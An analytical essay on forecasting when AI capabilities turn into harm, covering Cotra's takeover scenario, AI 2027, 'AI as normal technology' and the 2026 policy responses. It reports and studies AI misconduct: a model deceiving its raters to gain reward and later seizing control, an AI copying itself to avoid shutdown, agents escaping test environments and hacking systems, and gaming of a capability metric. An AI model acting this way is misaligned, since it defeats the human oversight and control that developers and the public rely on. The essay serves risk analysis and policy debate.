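A forecaster who knows when AI will first have a dangerous ability still does not know when it will cause harm. Before harm occurs, a company has to run the model, criminals or customers may have to get access to it, and safeguards have to fail. Companies, governments and the public can lengthen or shorten this delay, so a business-as-usual projection of harm has to hold their behaviour fixed as well as the pace of research.

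### From ability to harm

The length of the interval depends on the harm.

| Harm | What has to happen once the ability exists | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job losses | Companies build products, and employers come to trust them and reorganise work around them | Years or decades |
| An engineered disease | An attacker gets access to the AI, then materials, equipment and practical skill | Months or years |
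| A cyberattack by a person using AI | An attacker gets access to the AI and evades its safeguards | At most a few months |
| An AI escapes its developers' control | The company runs the model, perhaps only to test it | None |

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to change the economy slowly, but in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) they pointed out that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt it. They put publicly available models at most a few months behind the best ones, partly because anyone can download open-weight models. A company that withholds a dangerous model therefore delays misuse by a few months, unless governments also restrict open models.

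Harm can also come before a company releases anything. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. Harm of this kind can occur as soon as the ability exists.

### Cotra's baseline

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), asks what would happen if AI companies took only the obvious precautions. Ajeya Cotra fixes three things:

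- Companies race. They keep training the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity.
- Today's kind of training is enough. A company can reach AI that does frontier science by training one large model on many tasks and rewarding it when people rate its work highly.
- Safety work stays basic. Companies make their models behave well day to day, and do little specifically to prevent AI from seizing control.

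If all three hold, Cotra argues, an AI takeover is more likely than not. In her scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex. The people who rate Alex's work make mistakes, so a model that understands how Magma trains it can earn more reward by sometimes deceiving them. In the laboratory this does limited damage. Magma then uses many copies of Alex for research, and they soon work too fast for anyone to follow. At that point Alex can get more reward, or better achieve whatever other goals it has, by taking control than by pleasing its raters.

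Magma may catch and penalise an early attempt, but Cotra expects this to teach the model to be more patient. The penalty therefore provides little balancing feedback and mainly makes later warning signs harder to see.

Cotra calls the assumption about training plausible. She adopts the other two to make the problem clear, without believing they are true, though she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to race. The story also moves faster than she thought likely, but in 2022 she put the chance of AI this powerful arriving within ten years at more than 5%, which she considered significant.

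Her conditional probability is an upper limit on the overall risk only if relaxing each assumption makes a takeover less likely. For example, if there is a 30% chance that all three assumptions hold, and the chance of a takeover is 60% when they do and 10% otherwise, the overall risk is 25%. A pause or better safety work should lower the chance of a takeover. But if companies need a different training method to reach powerful AI, that method could be safer or more dangerous, and nobody can say which before seeing it.

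An article on Cold Takes, the blog that published Cotra's essay, describes a related method called "nearcasting", which assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. The assumption is most reasonable for short-range forecasts, because laws, safety research and public attitudes have less time to change.

### The two endings of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), by contrast, guessed in *AI 2027* how people would respond, period by period. In their scenario, the United States and China race to automate AI research, and each government takes over its country's effort. A whistleblower then tells the *New York Times* about the leading company's AI, and a committee of company heads and officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the committee continues in order to stay ahead of China, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the "slowdown"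 ending, the committee spends more time on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend). Humanity survives, and whoever controls the AI has enormous power.

They finished the race ending first, by repeatedly writing what seemed the most plausible next step. They then wrote the other ending because they wanted a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. They say they aimed for accuracy and do not recommend either course.

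*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay in a series where staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give their own views, calls the race ending of *AI 2027* the only realistic one and says that the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". It predicts that an AI able to foresee a shutdown would copy itself elsewhere in advance, partly because it would have read *AI 2027*, and that political leaders would treat misalignment as a management problem. If one country paused, the essay continues, the other would overtake it, and if both did, some developers would move abroad. It argues that only a worldwide moratorium would be likely to work.

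A reviewer of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine also finds the race ending far-fetched. One of the scenario's authors had called it "a conservative position where the trends don't change", but the reviewer replies that those trends require very generous assumptions about money. In the second quarter of 2027, the scenario's leading company has revenue of $120 billion while using at least 80% of its computing power for research. When the review was written, OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. The reviewer also thinks that governments that had lived with nuclear deterrence would fear a sudden AI advantage on either side and want ways to verify what the other had.

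The two critics disagree mainly about politics, which cannot be settled by the scenario because the committee's actions are assumptions in it. On practical limits, the Inference reviewer expected AI that codes better than any person to make research 1.2 to 3 times as fast, since researchers would still wait for computers to run experiments. The scenario assumes 5 times. METR's central estimates for Anthropic imply a speedup of about 1.7 times already, without such an AI, so the lower half of the reviewer's range now looks too cautious.

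The MIRI essay also explains why the scenario was likely to predict events too early even if every step in it was reasonable. The scenario leaves out wars, tariffs on chips and other shocks because no single one was likely. But at least one usually happens, and such shocks can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. A scenario without shocks can therefore be the most probable single path and still be faster than most of the others.

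### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and people's adoption of those products, each with its own speed limits. They expect the economic effects to take decades. Their forecast doesn't require AI to stop improving, so a steep trend in test scores is no evidence against it.

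The newsletter AI as Normal Technology gives examples of slow adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on a given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are well known.

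They also think AI's effects on society are harder to predict than the technology. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast described the AI of the following years remarkably well, but got the direction of its social effects mostly wrong, as he has conceded. This is only one forecast, but it is a reason for caution about scenarios that extend an accurate technical trend to predict politics.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team's reply for the AI Futures Project, disputes both the slow adoption and the speed limits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* makes the narrower objection that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and later stop resembling those of earlier technologies.

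The two camps later found they agreed about more than they had expected. In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that do virtually everything people can do, at least as well and more cheaply, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They still disagree about whether companies can build it in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit the pace.

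Economic evidence from 2026 so far supports the normal-technology view. Derek Thompson, a journalist who doesn't share Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI's dangers, agreed with them in the spring that growth was about average, unemployment was under 5%, and employment was rising even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view has done less well on research and safety. Both camps expected that automating part of AI research would speed it up, "but not dramatically so", because people would still have to do the rest. METR then estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled when AI was leading about a quarter of the company's research. Both camps also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries by itself, but OpenAI's models produced major results in mathematics in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that benefits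 and risks arise when companies deploy AI, "not when it is developed", and that keeping unaligned AI under control did not seem particularly hard. The agents that got out of test environments are evidence against both claims.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. They don't think it has. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is based on two case studies. A forecaster can reasonably use the long delays they project for job losses, but would be unwise to apply them to cyberattacks or a loss of control.

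### Responses in 2026 that could delay harm

Many of the responses in 2026 were non-binding statements. In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence appeal called "We Must Act Now" (Görgen 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed (Warrier 2026, *AI Can Disrupt Jobs, Not Doom Humanity*). In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape (Zvi, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

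In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. But people can hold that opinion without voting on it, so it puts only indirect pressure on governments.

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed a more specific set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In May Kapoor and Narayanan had complained that Washington had done nothing concrete about auditing, although people on both sides of the debate wanted it. Auditors may find a weak safeguard before it fails, but these deadlines do not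 limit the pace of research.

The European Commission has stronger powers. The Next Web reported in August that, since the 2nd of that month, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps before the end of the year.

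Regulators can act only on what they know about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that Europe's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, and that some cases may go unreported. One of its examples is a breach of an Australian government health portal in June 2026. According to Information Age, an OpenAI agent was responsible, and the government did not hear of it until September. As with epidemics, people who learn of a danger late respond to a situation that has already changed. If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, for example, it grows by about 70% during a three-month delay.

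On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made the most ambitious proposal, suggesting that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the suggested measure is log-perplexity. In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that log-perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. Kaplan also expected it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it does not capture. A limit on log-perplexity could therefore flatten the measured trend while AI kept improving almost as fast, and anyone who later compared a projection of log-perplexity with the outcome would think that the limit had slowed AI.

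Public alarm also fades. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one episode a year in which safety fears dominate public debate, starting with a 2023 open letter that asked for a pause. The September 2026 episode followed a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who said AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. As in the models of climate opinion, a scare probably has a lasting effect only if it changes laws before people forget it.

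### Responses that could bring harm forward

Good evidence that AI is powerful gives people a reason to be careful, but also a reason to get it before their rivals do. At the United Nations in September, Trump said that whoever wins at "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, simply "wins". Dawn reported in March that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, of ceding ground to China. The feedback is reinforcing because better AI makes winning look more valuable, which attracts more money and political support, which produce better AI.

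Competition also limits what a careful company can do alone. Kokotajlo asked an audience of about a hundred people, roughly 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own research. The typical answer was about three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). He then asked how much of that lead the company would give up to develop more safely, and the usual answer was a third. This informal show of hands suggests that people who know the industry expect about one month of voluntary delay. According to the MIRI essay, the leaders are less than three months apart, which would leave even less time to give up.

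Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the AI school at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, told Warrier that talk of only scary outcomes is "a narrative set by the West" to keep others away from AI. Governments that believe this have little reason to cooperate on a slowdown. But Ravindran also wants investors to stop funding research into superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so someone can distrust the warnings without supporting the AI race.

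METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled covers the period up to October. By then the summer's appeals, the Commission's new powers and the accord were all in place, though some were only weeks old and may still have an effect. Through October, at least, the factors speeding Anthropic up clearly outweighed those slowing it down.

### Three candidate bounds on timing

Some responses bring the projected date forward and others delay it, so the business-as-usual date is not automatically a bound. Suppose that AI would take 20 months to reach some dangerous ability at the pace of December 2026.

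| What people do from now on | Months needed | Date of the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry doubles the pace at once | 10 | October 2027 |
| The pace stays the same | 20 | August 2028 |
| The leading company pauses for one month | 21 | September 2028 |
| Companies agree to halve the pace | 40 | April 2030 |
| Governments enforce a two-year halt, after which today's pace resumes | 44 | August 2030 |
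| Governments enforce a permanent halt | – | Never |

**Earliest date with all brakes omitted.** A forecast that leaves out regulation, caution and accidents, and keeps the pace unchanged, gives August 2028. This is too late to be the earliest possible date, because rivalry could bring the ability forward to October 2027 or sooner. A valid bound would have to allow for rivalry, assume that harm follows as soon as the ability exists, and use a defensible limit on how fast AI can speed up its own development. Nobody has established such a limit. If these conditions were met, no policy that only slows AI down could make the bound false, so a government could safely use it as a deadline for having safeguards ready.

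Setting a latest date requires assuming a minimum pace of progress. A lasting halt would break that assumption, and so could a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Zvi writes that "if we do nothing to slow down", he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to an AI that can fully automate AI research existed by the end of 2028. The evidence supports only conditional, probabilistic claims of this kind. The MIRI essay, which predicts disaster by default, expresses doubt that anyone involved in *AI 2027* gives transformative AI more than a 95% chance of arriving within twenty years.

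A latest date for harm is even harder to establish, because the ability to cause harm may exist without harm ever following. The closest substitute is a minimum hazard rate. If someone could show that the risk of catastrophe after a certain date would be at least 2% a year, the chance of one within ten years of that date would be at least 18%. They would have to rule out safeguards that could push the risk below 2%.

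The *AI 2027* team has published something close to a range for each of two named policies. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They define such a researcher roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. In July the same group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify that both comply. Rodriguez and Cox explain that superintelligence arrives in 2040 under this plan, after a decade of cautious work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a member of the group on spreading the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

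The two dates don't measure what the policy would achieve, because they refer to different milestones and the group calls *Plan A* a proposal. Under the plan, governments would choose to wait until 2040, and a forecaster would still have to estimate how long their agreement would hold. The MIRI essay predicts that both countries would do secret research under any such deal. If the agreement collapsed after three years, superintelligence could arrive years before 2040. It might even take less time to arrive after the collapse than it would have taken from today, because chips and methods would have improved in the meantime.

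A useful range should be conditional on a policy that an outsider can check, such as a cap on the computing power used in any one training run. The condition "no substantial deliberate slowdown" is too vague. If research slows in 2027 because auditors find faults and the Commission blocks a model, people could disagree about whether the condition held. The forecasters could prevent this by saying now which measures would count as a deliberate slowdown and giving a separate range for each.

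### Whether to publish the dates

The main argument for publishing business-as-usual dates is that people act on them. Millions read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Cotra argues that people are much more likely to coordinate if they agree about what would happen without any special effort. She also argues that debates about the likelihood of a takeover tend to get stuck on how people would respond. The MIRI essay adds that nations can abandon a race only once each knows that the others also think it is a bad idea.

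But a date can also encourage the race it warns about. A government that reads that AI research will be automated in 2027 may conclude that it has one year to win. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that some people mix predictions with recommendations, hoping to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. They tried to avoid this by stating that the scenario recommends nothing, but a reader can still take the race as inevitable. The MIRI essay accepts the danger and argues for telling the truth anyway, while insisting that countries can make binding agreements. That seems right if the published scenario includes an alternative readers can believe in, but its author says the slowdown ending doesn't offer one. *Plan A* may be more persuasive because it is an actual recommendation.

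Narayanan and Kapoor object to making such projections at all. They argue that nobody can foresee the social effects of AI, so they would put the effort into measuring what AI is doing now and into resilience, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA and finding security flaws in hospitals and schools. These measures help no matter when the dangers arrive. But a government with a limited budget has to decide which to pay for first, and for that it needs some idea of how soon each danger could arrive.

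Readers also take the dates as forecasts, but the dates have changed repeatedly. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave middle estimates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for strong AGI. By November 2025 these had become 2030, 2035 and 2033. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's estimate for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, which it attributed to new models, new measurements and a lower threshold. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed "huge weaknesses" in the forecasters' main method, including doubt about whether any finite time horizon corresponds to automated coding.

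Forecasters are right to revise an estimate when evidence arrives, but a reader who sees only the new date cannot tell whether the forecasters have learned something about AI or governments have changed course. If the group published a separate date for each of several policies, new evidence about AI would move all the dates, while a new law would change only which date applies.
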